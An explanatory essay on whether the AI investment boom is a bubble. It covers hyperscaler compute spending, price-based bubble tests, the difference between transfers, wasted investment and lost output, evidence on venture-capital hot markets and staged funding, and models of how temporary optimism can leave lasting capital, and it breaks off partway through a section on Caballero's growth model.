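# Do AI investment bubbles destroy value or fund useful experiments? Venture booms, compute spending and economy-wide losses

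## What counts as a bubble, and what counts as a loss

An economic bubble is a period when an asset's price is well above what its future income can justify. Examples include British railway shares in the 1840s, internet shares in the late 1990s and American houses before the 2008 financial crisis. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be in one too, because companies and investors are putting money into chips, data centers and AI developers faster than customers are paying for the results. Economists, executives and central bankers disagree about whether the boom is a bubble, and even more about what a bubble would cost. Some think speculative booms pay for risky experiments and lasting infrastructure that cautious investors would never fund. Others expect a bust of this size to cut spending, credit and jobs for people who never bought AI shares.

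### How big the boom is

Most of the money goes into the compute buildout, which means building data centers and buying chips and power for them to train and run AI. The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had combined capital spending of more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026, up from about $250 billion in 2024. Amazon plans to spend the most, at $220 billion.

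Four of the hyperscalers spent roughly $560 billion on AI infrastructure over 2024 and 2025 and earned about $35 billion from AI, according to *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026). Goswami also cites the research firm IDC, which put AI infrastructure spending by all buyers worldwide at $318 billion in 2025, more than double the year before. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimates in *Progress and peril* (2026) that five hyperscalers will spend more than $1 trillion on AI across 2025 and 2026. None of these figures includes off-balance-sheet commitments, which are binding promises to pay in future that accounting rules do not yet count as debt.

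Private investors are the other big source of money. They put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026). Adding this to the hyperscalers' total could count the same dollar twice. A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) raises money from investors and pays much of it to cloud companies, which build data centers to serve the lab.

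Share prices have fallen since the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, set a record on 6 October 2026. Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* that the index fell 3.7% on 20 November in a sell-off of AI shares, leaving it more than 10% below its record. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost all its gains for the year. Another fall on 4 December left the S&P 500 at about 7,297 and the Nasdaq at about 24,187, according to preliminary figures in The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Investors were reacting to one report that the chip designer Nvidia would probably file its quarterly accounts late and another that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets. The selling was mostly in AI-related shares. Nvidia was down 7.6% and the cloud company CoreWeave 11.8% during that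 session, while most American shares rose, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

### Why a high price is not proof

A 10% fall cannot settle whether prices were too high before it. For that one needs a benchmark, and the usual one is fundamental value: what an asset's future income is worth today. A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar now, so analysts shrink each year's expected income C by a discount rate r, which pays the holder for waiting and for bearing risk, and add up the results:

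V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Overvaluation means a price above V. If income grows forever at a steady rate g, and g is below r, the sum reduces to V = C₁/(r − g). Suppose a share will pay its holder $5 next year and the discount rate is 9%. If income grows by 4% a year, the share is worth $100. If it grows by 7%, the share is worth $250. Nobody can observe the growth rate of the next few decades, so a buyer at $250 and a sceptic who would pay $100 may disagree only about whether income will grow by 7% or 4% a year.

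Uncertainty about growth also raises the value itself. If the share is worth $100 at 4% growth and $250 at 7%, and both rates are equally likely, it is worth the average, $175. An analyst who uses the average growth rate, 5.5%, gets only $143 and will call $175 too high. Fast growth adds more to value than slow growth takes away, so a young technology with very uncertain growth can justify prices that look far too high relative to this year's profits.

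A later crash also doesn't prove that the earlier price was wrong. A company might have a one in ten chance of being worth $1,000 a share and otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring discounting and risk, $100 is a fair price, even though the buyer loses everything nine times out of ten. Wang and Chen cite a 2009 model by Pástor and Veronesi in which the shares of innovative firms rise and then fall simply because investors are learning how productive a new technology is. They also cite the economist Eugene Fama's objection that any test for mispricing is a joint test of the price and the analyst's model of what the price should be, so a failure may lie in either.

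Bubbles can still exist under these conditions, and even well-informed investors can hold them. In the standard model the price has two parts, P = F + B, where F is fundamental value and B is an extra amount that buyers pay only because they expect to resell. For anyone to hold the asset, B has to grow at least as fast as the return that investors require. If B is $20 and the required return is 8%, B must be worth $21.60 on average next year. If there is also a 10% chance that the bubble bursts and B drops to zero, B must reach $24 if the bubble survives, a rise of 20%. B must grow even faster if a burst is more likely, which is why economists test for bubbles by looking for accelerating growth in prices.

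A technology that works can still be overpriced. Goswami asks separately whether a technology works and whether today's bets on it pay off, and the internet shows why. The Nasdaq rose 572% between January 1995 and March 2000, then fell 78% by October 2002, erasing about $5 trillion of market value. Many companies in that boom had hardly any revenue. Cisco, which made network equipment, had real customers and profits, but its shares still reached 472 times yearly earnings in 1999. The internet went on to do most of what its enthusiasts had promised. Buyers of AI shares are betting on the suppliers' profits, but a technology can make its users rich without enriching its suppliers if competition pushes the price of the product down towards its cost.

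### Testing AI layer by layer

Wang and Chen think that "is AI a bubble?" is too coarse a question, since chip makers, cloud companies, data center developers, labs and software startups earn their money in different ways. They propose to run each layer through the same five tests:

1. Exposure. How much of a company's revenue or spending comes from AI, as opposed to its marketing?
2. Fundamentals. What is the company worth under several scenarios, including slow adoption, overbuilding, and a price war among similar models?
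3. Price dynamics. Is the price, or better the ratio of price to revenue, growing explosively?
4. Hype and issuance. Are media attention, share sales and funding rounds growing faster than the business?
5. Capital spending. Can the equipment pay for itself?

To pass the last test, yearly AI revenue has to cover the cost of the equipment divided by its useful life, plus running costs, plus the return that investors require on their capital. For example, if equipment costs $10 billion and lasts five years, running costs are $1 billion a year, and investors require a 10% return, revenue has to reach $4 billion a year ($2 billion + $1 billion + $1 billion). If the equipment is obsolete after three years, the required revenue rises to about $5.3 billion a year. Much of the dispute over data centers is about how long the equipment will remain useful.

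Wang and Chen call the AI boom "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". Chips look strongest in their review. Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter, including $75.2 billion from data centers, which is hard to dismiss as pure fantasy. The worry is that a few customers place most of the orders and may order twice during a shortage. Cloud companies have rich existing businesses, but some of their building is defensive, and capacity that only protects a market position can earn very little. Private labs look weaker. Their revenue is growing fast, but computing costs may consume the margin, and outsiders can't easily see the terms on which investors set the valuations. That has changed a little since the review was written, because Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Startups that resell other companies' models and speculative data center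 projects also look doubtful. Among public shares, those of the large infrastructure companies have the best support.

That is a judgement rather than a measurement, because Wang and Chen designed the tests and weighed other people's evidence by hand but did not run the tests themselves. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, ran one of them, the test of price dynamics, on twelve large technology and chip companies. Their method estimates how today's price depends on yesterday's. A coefficient of one on yesterday's price means that the price wanders at random, and a coefficient above one means that growth in the price is driving further growth. Volatile shares can produce false positives, so Sarkar and Wells adjusted the test for volatility that changes over time.

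They found bubbles at Alphabet (from October 2025), the chip manufacturer TSMC (from September 2025) and the memory maker Micron (from October 2025) that were still in progress when their data ended in early 2026. Nvidia had an earlier bubble, from November 2023 to September 2024. They found no sustained bubble at Microsoft, Apple or Amazon, or in the Nasdaq index as a whole between 2020 and 2026, though the same method identifies one in the Nasdaq from April 1995 to September 2000. In a simpler check of whole price histories since 2022, six of the twelve companies crossed the threshold, compared with about one expected by chance. An older version of the test, without the volatility adjustment, flagged eleven.

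The data fit the idea of localized bubbles reasonably well, but the Nvidia result is a reason to use the word "bubble" carefully. In November 2024, two months after its bubble had supposedly collapsed, Nvidia's shares stood at about $147, up from $18 at the start of 2023. The company's profits had also been growing explosively. A test that uses only prices cannot distinguish a bubble from explosive earnings growth, a limit that Wang and Chen stress for this whole family of methods.

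### Three kinds of loss

If some or all AI shares are overpriced, how much the country loses when they fall depends on which losses we count.

If a buyer pays $100 for a share whose future income is worth $40, and the price then drops to $40, the buyer loses $60. But the seller gained $60 by receiving $100 for something worth $40. Overvaluation by itself moves wealth from buyers to sellers, and the country has the same machines and engineers after the fall as before. If the price fell partly because bad news lowered the share's future income, however, part of the $60 is income that nobody will receive. The case also changes if the seller is a company issuing new shares, because the company may spend the $100 on construction.

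The second kind of loss comes from construction. If a data center costs $10 billion and turns out to be worth $4 billion to its users, the other $6 billion is lost rather than transferred to an earlier seller. The builders and chip makers were paid, but they used labor, materials and electricity that could have made something else. Economists call this overinvestment, which means spending real resources on projects that return less than they cost. The $4 billion is the residual value, or what an asset is still worth to its users after a bust.

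The owner's loss can be larger than the waste. If a glut drives rents so low that the owner collects only $1 billion in total on a $10 billion investment, the owner loses $9 billion. But users get $4 billion of service for $1 billion, so $3 billion of the owner's loss is a transfer to users and the other $6 billion is waste.

The third loss falls on people who had no part in the investment. Suppose lenders become cautious and shareholders feel poorer, so lending and spending fall, and 50,000 people in shops, restaurants and small building firms lose a year's work. If each would have produced $100,000 of goods and services, the lost output is $5 billion. Nobody gains that output, and no building remains for a later owner to buy cheaply.

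News reports of a crash usually give the fall in market value, such as the $5 trillion for the dot-com crash. That figure includes both transfers and waste but not lost work. Adding the three losses together would count some of the damage twice, because part of the $6 billion wasted on a data center also lowers its owner's share price.

### Two verdicts

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, gave the best-known version of the optimistic view in Turin on 3 October 2025, when he called the AI boom "a kind of industrial bubble, as opposed to financial bubbles" (Paoli, *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI's Sam Altman*, 2025). He said that every experiment gets funded in such a bubble, "the good ideas and the bad ideas", and that investors have trouble telling them apart (Advisor Perspectives, *Bezos Says AI Spending Boom Is a Bubble That Will Pay Off*, 2025). He cited the biotechnology boom of the 1990s,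 which produced life-saving drugs even though many listed companies failed. Once the winners emerge, he said, "society benefits from those inventions" (NDTV, *Amazon Boss Jeff Bezos Calls AI Boom 'Kind Of Industrial Bubble'*). Bezos is not a neutral party, since Amazon plans to spend more on the buildout in 2026 than any of its three main rivals.

BIS is the most prominent proponent of the darker view. Its economists expect AI to raise productivity, but in June 2026 they warned that disappointing returns could turn the boom into a "protracted investment bust", and they noted that comparable booms had ended in economy-wide recessions. Opinion within BIS varies. In a shorter BIS paper, *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged that the risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate", though they added that share prices had run far ahead of what debt markets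 were pricing in.

Bezos was talking mainly about the second loss and what society gets in exchange for it. BIS is worried about the third. Bezos made one exception to his optimism, for banking bubbles like that of 2008, which he called "just bad", so his verdict also depends on how much of the buildout is funded with borrowed money.

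## How abundant venture capital pays for risky experiments

Bezos's defense of industrial bubbles depends on the claim that when money is plentiful, investors pay for experiments they would otherwise refuse. Economists have tested this claim mainly on venture capital, the money that specialized funds invest in young private companies in exchange for shares. The funds raise this money from pension funds, university endowments and similar institutions. The funds recover it, if at all, when a startup sells shares to the public (a flotation) or a larger company buys the startup.

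Most venture investments fail, and the gains on a few cover the losses on the rest. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, cite one sample in which about half of the startups returned nothing and another in which 10% of the investments produced 85% of the returns. The venture firm Sequoia paid $12.5 million for a stake in Google in 1999 and sold it for $4 billion. Bessemer, another well-known firm, had the chance to invest in Google, but one of its partners saw no need for another search engine run by students. Bessemer also turned down Intel, Apple and eBay.

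### Paying in stages

Since even good investors can't pick winners in advance, they invest in stages. In their review *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021) compare each funding round to an experiment. The money buys information about the startup and the chance to invest more if the results are good. An investor who stops after bad results loses only the money already invested. Economists call this chance to continue, without an obligation to do so, a real option.

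An example shows what the option is worth. Two startups each need $5 million now for a test and $20 million later to build the product. Investors will pay the second sum only if the test goes well. One startup is experimental: it has a 20% chance of good results, and the finished product would then pay $68 million. The other is safe, with an 80% chance of good results and a payoff of $32 million. Ignoring interest, and assuming that investors can always find the second sum, the two are worth the same (in millions of dollars):

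Experimental: −5 + 0.2 × (68 − 20) = +4.6

Safe: −5 + 0.8 × (32 − 20) = +4.6

The option to stop is worth much more to investors in the experimental startup. It saves them $20 million in 80% of cases, or $16 million on average. In the safe startup, it saves $20 million in only 20% of cases, or $4 million on average.

### When the next round may not come

Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that anyone will provide the $20 million, even after good results. This is financing risk, the risk that a sound startup finds no investors for its next round because capital has dried up. Each startup's value falls to −5 + 0.5 × 9.6 = −0.2, so a careful investor refuses both, even though their technology and customers haven't changed. Each startup needs at least a 52% chance of refinancing to be worth funding in stages.

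Investors could protect a startup by providing the full $25 million upfront. The safe startup would then be worth funding, with a value of 0.8 × 32 − 25 = +$0.6 million, but the experimental one would not, at 0.2 × 68 − 25 = −$11.4 million. Each is worth less than it would be if refinancing were guaranteed, and the difference is exactly the value of the option to stop.

| Value in millions of dollars | Experimental startup | Safe startup |
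|---|---|---|
| Staged funding, refinancing certain | +4.6 | +4.6 |
| Staged funding, 50% chance of refinancing | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Everything paid at the start | −11.4 | +0.6 |

*Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) compares a coal power plant with a refinery for a new biofuel. Investors can commit all the money for the coal plant at once because the technology is already proven. The refinery needs a pilot plant and then a demonstration plant, so its backers must raise more money at each step and may be unable to. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that a cold market, in which funding is scarce, hurts the most innovative companies most, and that very novel technologies may need a hot market to get through their early years.

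The example assumes that a startup with $25 million in the bank will spend it even after a bad test. Some venture contracts release the second sum only when the startup passes a milestone. But founders usually want to carry on, and with a new technology it is hard to specify in advance which results should end the project and which should lead to another attempt. A contract is therefore a weaker substitute for the investor's freedom to walk away when the project is more novel.

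The example also doesn't explain why investors would refuse to fund a startup after a good test, when $20 million buys a product worth $68 million. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf showed that the fear of losing later funding rounds cannot by itself deter rational investors. It must also lower the payoff on the money they invest today. In their model, it does so by reducing the price at which a startup can sell itself, because a buyer can offer less to a company that has no other source of cash.

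The effect can be strong. If the numbers behind their charts are read as millions of dollars, a startup needs $100 million a round. Each round brings a 50% chance of a sale, a 20% chance of failure and a 30% chance that the startup needs another round. A buyer pays $300 million if funding is plentiful and $100 million if it has dried up. Investors require a 10% return, and either kind of market has an 80% chance of lasting into the next round. With guaranteed funding, the startup is worth $50 million. In a hot market that might end, it is worth about $23 million, and in a cold market about −$35 million. Investors who expect others to stay away are therefore right to do the same, which makes their expectation come true.

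Having more cash doesn't easily solve this problem. An investor with enough for two rounds would still expect to lose money on the second, and so would keep the cash when that round came. To avoid this, the investor has to commit in advance or be able to fund every round indefinitely. Indefinitely funding a startup that needs $5 million a year takes $50 million invested at a 10% return. Large companies that pay for research out of their own profits can keep funding it, so their research should vary less over the cycle than that of startups.

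### What happened to startups from hot markets

If the theory is right, startups that get their first money in hot markets should fail more often but produce bigger successes. In their 2013 study, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf checked this for 12,285 American startups that raised their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2004, and followed them to the end of 2010. They measured how hot a quarter was by counting the startups that got their first money in it. The raw averages for busier and quieter quarters look like this:

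| | Busier quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups first funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first round | $5.9m | $4.3m |
| Share that went bankrupt | 32% | 18% |
| Share that floated | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at flotation | $376m | $200m |
| Patents in first three years (floated startups) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent (floated startups) | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf adjusted for industry, period, location, the startup's age and the money it had raised. Going from a fairly quiet quarter for venture funding (the 25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) raised the chance of bankruptcy from 20% to 35%. Among startups that went public in the same year, the same change raised their value when they did so by $54 million. Startups from busy quarters also filed more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. Such citations are a common measure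 of an invention's influence.

More failures together with bigger successes suggest that investors took more risk. If they had simply become careless, their startups would have failed more often, but the successes would have stayed the same size or shrunk. The startups were also younger when they first got funding, and fewer investors shared each deal. Both findings fit the theory, since investors who expect plenty of later funding have less need for partners to share the burden.

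The failures may have another cause, though. A startup that raised its first round in 1999 had to look for its second after the dot-com crash. Some sound companies must have failed because they couldn't raise more money, and their failure is no evidence of how bold the original idea was. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf left out startups first funded in 1998–2000, the link between busy quarters and failure shrank by more than half but did not disappear. The link between busy quarters and flotation value hardly changed.

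In the example above, investors who believed that refinancing was certain, when the true chance was 50%, would have backed both startups at an expected loss. A hot market helps experiments only if it lasts until they are finished. A bust can also hurt startups outside the sector that boomed. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Townsend, which found that after the dot-com crash, venture firms with large holdings in information technology became more likely to stop funding their other companies, such as biotech startups.

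### Money or ideas?

Hot markets might also arise because a promising but uncertain technology attracts investors. Many of the startups they fund would then fail because the technology is uncertain, and the abundance of money would be a result of the risky opportunities, with no effect of its own.

To find out whether investors changed their behavior, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's deals in busy quarters with their deals in quiet ones (a method called investor fixed effects). The link between busy quarters and failure was almost the same as before, so an influx of naive newcomers can't explain it. The link between busy quarters and flotation value fell by about 25%, so changes in who was investing explain part of the bigger successes.

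Everyone could still have been responding to better or riskier ideas. To test this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf needed a change in the supply of venture money that was unrelated to startups, and they found a candidate in leveraged buyout funds. These funds borrow money to buy established companies, often in old industries. Pension funds and endowments tend to set a single "private equity" budget for both buyout and venture funds, so when buyout funds are popular, more money reaches startups too. The researchers used the sums that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier to predict venture activity, and looked only at the predicted part. The link between venture activity and failure became slightly stronger, and the link with flotation value more than doubled.

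This method, called an instrumental variable, works only if buyout fundraising affects startups solely through the supply of venture money. That is hard to believe entirely, because low interest rates or a general appetite for risk could fill buyout funds and, two years later, still influence what founders attempt and what buyers pay for startups. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf got similar results when they controlled for current buyout fundraising, but this can't rule out every such influence. The data also cover only 80 quarters and few separate booms. The evidence that extra money leads investors to fund riskier startups is fairly good, but I would not rely on the estimated size of the effect.

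Howell and colleagues studied recessions, using 2.68 million American patents from 1976 to 2017. A patent from an early-stage venture-backed startup had about a 3% chance of being among the 1% most cited of its month in normal times, and about a 2% chance in recessions. During recessions, these startups' patents also drew on a narrower range of fields and cited less scientific research. Later-stage startups showed no such decline. The number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% in recessions, while the number of late-stage deals hardly changed.

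Several details suggest a shortage of money partly caused the decline. Companies that patented in both good times and bad produced equally good patents in each, so the decline came from a change in which startups were patenting. Startups that had raised money in the six months before a recession showed no clear decline, despite facing the same economy. Venture firms also shifted toward companies they had already invested in. Biotech's share of deals did not rise in recessions. We would expect it to rise if investors were avoiding weak consumer demand, because demand for new medicines depends little on the business cycle.

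Howell and colleagues don't claim that money is the only explanation. Because they compare recessions with all other times, their results show that scarcity harms innovation, but not that a bubble produces better inventions than an ordinary good year.

### Do the extra experiments pay?

Riskier investments are not necessarily good ones, even for the investors. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared investors who had made at least five investments in the previous two years with less experienced investors. In hot markets, failures increased by about the same amount in both groups, but only the experienced investors had a detectable increase in the value of their successes. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only this group made money from its riskier investments. The estimates are imprecise, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that the less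 experienced investors did well.

The $54 million figure is also based only on the 11% of startups that went public. If a hot market makes it harder to go public, only the strongest startups will do so, and their average value will rise even if investors took no extra risk. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found similar results for median values and for all sales and IPOs above $50 million. These checks show that a few very large companies did not create the pattern, but they can't correct for this selection.

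By a rough calculation, flotation value per startup funded was about 10% lower in busy quarters than in quiet ones. The share of startups that went public was almost a quarter lower (10% against 13%), which outweighed a $54 million gain in average value among those that floated, about 17% of the $311 million average. The raw averages are higher for busy quarters ($38 million per startup, against $26 million in quiet ones), but they mix years in which share prices were very different. Neither calculation subtracts the money invested. The study is good evidence that outcomes became more spread out, but weak evidence that the average outcome improved.

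Some of the extra money also buys the same startups at higher prices. Janeway and colleagues cite Gompers and Lerner's finding that doubling the money flowing into venture funds raised startup valuations by 7–20%. The higher prices transfer money from investors to founders and earlier shareholders without paying for any additional experiments. Janeway and colleagues also cite evidence that funds launched in booms earned lower returns. If investors as a group do worse in booms, the case for booms has to rest on benefits to other people.

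High share prices are a poor guide to those benefits. In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022) examined more than a million patents of listed American companies. They counted an industry as being in a bubble if its shares had at least doubled in two years, had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points over the same period, and had gained more than 50% over five years. They acknowledge that this rule will catch some genuine booms. They estimated a patent's value from the rise in the company's market value when it received the patent. In bubbles, this value was about 30% higher per patent, and 40–50% higher when they added up each company's patents for the year. Profits over the next five years were no better than usual.

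That concerns private value, or what an invention earns its owner. Its social value also includes the effects on everyone else, and part of the owner's gain may be sales taken from rivals. Outside bubbles, a company's shares tend to fall when its competitors innovate. In bubbles, Haddad and colleagues found little or no such fall, although competitors' inventions hurt sales just as much as they did outside bubbles. They attribute this to disagreement among investors about which company will win. Each company's shareholders believe in that company and ignore news about its rivals. If so, adding up the share prices of competing companies would count some of the same future customers more than once.

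Bubbles produce more inventions. In *How Speculation Affects the Market and Outcome-Based Values of Innovation*, Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022) found about 15% more patents in a technology class during a bubble. But more patents can mean more copies of a bad idea. The paper describes how, after William Phips recovered 34 tons of treasure from sunken Spanish ships in the 1680s, inventors registered 17 patents for recovering underwater treasure between 1691 and 1693, a large number for the time. Investors put a lot of money into the new companies, but their expeditions found only a few cannons.

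### Where the AI money went

The argument for hot markets is that they fund many small bets on different ideas. The AI boom has funded some of these bets, but much of the money has gone to a few companies. Startups worldwide raised a record $510 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $440 billion raised in all of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic took $217 billion, or 43%. In the second quarter, 16 companies with rounds of at least $1 billion took 53% of the money, and seven of them were frontier labs, according to Crunchbase data reported by Pipeline Road (2026).

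Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, is even more concentrated. *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (James, 2026) reports that these companies raised about $70 billion in 18 deals in the second quarter, with $65 billion going to Anthropic in a single deal. In the previous quarter, OpenAI raised $120 billion in one round. By comparison, all generative AI companies, including labs, raised a total of $73.6 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Struta (2025).

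Startups other than OpenAI and Anthropic still raise a lot of money. They raised $293 billion in the first half of 2026, well above the $220 billion that all startups, including those two, raised in an average half of 2025. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2’26* (2026) reports more than 8,300 deals across the Americas, Asia and Europe in the second quarter. Investors also still fund other fields. Chauhan's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025) reports that in the third quarter of 2025, health and biotech startups raised $15.8 billion and hardware startups, including makers of robots, chips and quantum computers, raised $16.2 billion. AI took almost two thirds of venture funding in the third quarter of 2026, and International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) describes the recipients as a mix of new companies and familiar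 large ones.

The fall in the number of deals is more worrying for the optimistic view. Venture funding reached $698.3 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). Dominguez (2026) reported in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* that the number of deals fell by 23%. If both figures compare the same periods, the average deal has become about 2.6 times as large. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measured hot markets by the number of startups receiving their first funding rather than by dollars invested. Deal counts also include later rounds, so the measures differ, but the fall suggests that investors are funding fewer new experiments in 2026, even though they are investing more money.

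Janeway and colleagues describe how extra late-stage capital can either encourage or discourage experiments. They cite work by Bernstein and others on the years after 2014, when very large late rounds became common and fewer startups got early-stage money. If late-stage investors use the extra capital to back more companies, early investors try more ideas because their startups have a better chance of getting later funding. If late-stage investors write bigger checks to the same few companies, those companies gain a large advantage over rivals, early investors crowd into startups that already look like winners, and customers get fewer alternatives. In the 2026 figures, the extra capital seems to be going more into bigger checks than into more companies.

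Takeovers may further reduce the number of competing companies. AI startups bought 195 other startups in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026). Such sales reward early investors, who can then fund new companies, but each one removes an independent competitor.

A large funding round may pay for hundreds of research projects at a frontier lab. But the lab's managers decide which of them to stop, and several labs are pursuing much the same goal. The hot-market evidence also doesn't extend to these labs. Startups in the 2013 study raised an average of $5.5 million in their first round, and Anthropic's $65 billion round was almost 12,000 times as large. A lab that also signs long contracts for computing power gives up part of the option to stop that makes staged funding valuable, because it owes the money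 whatever its research finds.

### AI products sold below cost

Companies have also sold AI products for less than they cost to run in order to find out what customers want. An early example is GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, charged individuals $10 a month for it. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023, citing an unnamed person familiar with the figures, that early that year Microsoft had been losing an average of more than $20 a month per user, and up to $80 on some.

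Whether such a subsidy is wasteful depends on how much the user values the service. A programmer who values it at $20 and pays $10 gains $10, but the company loses $20, so together they are $10 worse off. If the programmer values it at $50, together they are $20 better off. A low price attracts both kinds of customer, so revenue from subsidized products is weak evidence of how many customers would stay if they had to pay the full cost.

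Copilot survived, and in 2025 GitHub kept the $10 plan but began to limit how often subscribers could use the more expensive models and to charge for additional requests. Heavy users then paid for more of the costs they created. Microsoft could wait for this because it had large profits from other products. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expected large companies to have this protection from financing risk.

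Windsurf, a venture-backed startup with a rival coding tool, had no such profits. Its gross margins were "very negative", meaning the product cost far more to run than customers paid, according to an unnamed source in an August 2025 TechCrunch report. OpenAI had planned to buy the company for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed in July 2025. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of his colleagues. Days later another AI coding startup, Cognition, bought what was left, including the product and its customers. The tool survived the breakup, and investors recovered money from a loss-making business, because larger companies still had cash to spend on AI.

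## How temporary optimism can leave an economy permanently richer

Many investments in a new technology pay off only if other people invest too, whereas the case for hot markets treats startups as experiments that succeed or fail independently. An online shop in 1996 needed customers with internet connections, and few people would pay for a connection if there was nothing to do online. In *Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation* (2024), Hobart and Huber argue that a bubble can overcome this problem, because a shared vision of the future leads people to make complementary investments at the same time.

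### Investments that pay only together

Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* quotes an example from the dot-com boom. Internet providers and search engines made online shops a more promising business. The shops encouraged other websites to rely on advertising, and those websites produced free content, which gave the internet providers a better product to sell.

Suppose a cloud company and a software company are each considering a $10 million project. If both invest, each project brings in $15 million. If only one invests, its project brings in $4 million. Each company should therefore invest only if it thinks the other is at least 55% likely to do so. With the same technology and costs, both will make a profit if they are confident enough to invest, but neither will invest if both are cautious.

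However, the confident companies aren't overpaying, because the income is there once both have invested, so this isn't a bubble in the usual sense. Bayesian Investor's *Boom* (2024) makes a similar complaint, calling the claim that bubbles are good "somewhat true", partly because Hobart and Huber's book defines bubbles in a way that favors its conclusion. Shared confidence can also lead people to invest together in a bad project. If the two companies would earn only $8 million each when both invest, optimism makes both lose money. Hobart and Huber distinguish good bubbles, which they call inflection bubbles, from more damaging ones such as the subprime mortgage bubble, but investors have to tell them apart before they know the outcome.

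A second argument for manias holds even if investors don't depend on each other. *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth* (Morck, 2021) starts from the premise that inventors capture only a fraction of what their inventions are worth to society, so investors chronically underfund innovation. A mania that pours money into a new technology may partly make up for this shortfall, even if the last investors to arrive earn very little.

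Neither argument explains how a boom could leave a lasting benefit after investors discover they were too optimistic. To explain that, we need to describe how their beliefs change and what gets built in the meantime.

### Prices that fall although the technology works

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which technology shares can soar and crash without anyone making a mistake. When a new technology appears, nobody knows how much it will raise productivity. A few small firms try it while everyone else watches. If the results are good enough, the whole economy adopts it.

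Good results raise the small firms' expected profits, which pushes their share prices up. They also make it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology, so a later disappointment would hurt all investors at once. Investors can't avoid that risk by diversifying, so they demand a higher return, which pushes prices down. The first effect is stronger early on, but the second can be stronger shortly before adoption.

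Pástor and Veronesi simulated this economy 50,000 times. Only about 2% of the runs ended in adoption, and in those runs the new firms' share prices, relative to book value, rose and then fell for an average of five years. Investors never expected the fall. The pattern appears only when we look back at the few technologies that succeeded, as historians of bubbles do. Pástor and Veronesi found signs of their mechanism in the dot-com years, when the Nasdaq's sensitivity to the overall market doubled between 1997 and 2002 and its volatility tripled. They found similar signs in American railroad shares before the Civil War.

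Pástor and Veronesi's mechanism has not held up well. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the model with the original code. With the standard settings, share prices crashed only in a simplified version, where the economy makes an all-or-nothing decision on one fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can switch the decision from never adopting the technology to adopting it immediately, and the risk jumps. If the economy can adopt the technology at any time, good news brings adoption forward gradually, and share prices rise throughout. For this more realistic version, Pástor and Veronesi had reported only the ratio of price to book value, which does rise and fall, but mainly because book value grows quickly.

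The dot-com crash doesn't fit either. Share prices should have fallen while profits were still improving, but Gutierrez and Ready found that dot-com companies' profitability was falling sharply at the time. In their data, which end in December 2025, AI share prices and profits rose together. The sell-off of 4 December 2026 followed bad news about AI companies, so it looks like ordinary disappointment.

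A boom can leave a lasting benefit after such a disappointment only if high share prices change what gets built. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, they don't. If they did, optimism could change the economy before fading.

### From high prices to more capital

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, MIT economist Caballero (2026) argues that temporary optimism can leave an economy permanently richer. He revised the paper substantially during the year. In the July version, investors overestimate what AI capital will earn, so they fund a lot of construction, and the economy may stay richer even after prices come back down.

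The first step is that high prices raise investment. Economists use q for the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If equipment that costs $100 to build is worth $120 on the stock market, q is 1.2, and companies have a reason to build more. In the model:

growth rate of capital = ψ × ln(q) − δ

Here ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Caballero illustrates the model with ψ = 0.4 and δ = 5%. The capital stock then stays constant when q is about 1.13. At 1.20 it grows by 2.3% a year. (The constant level is above 1 because the model makes it costly to install capital.)

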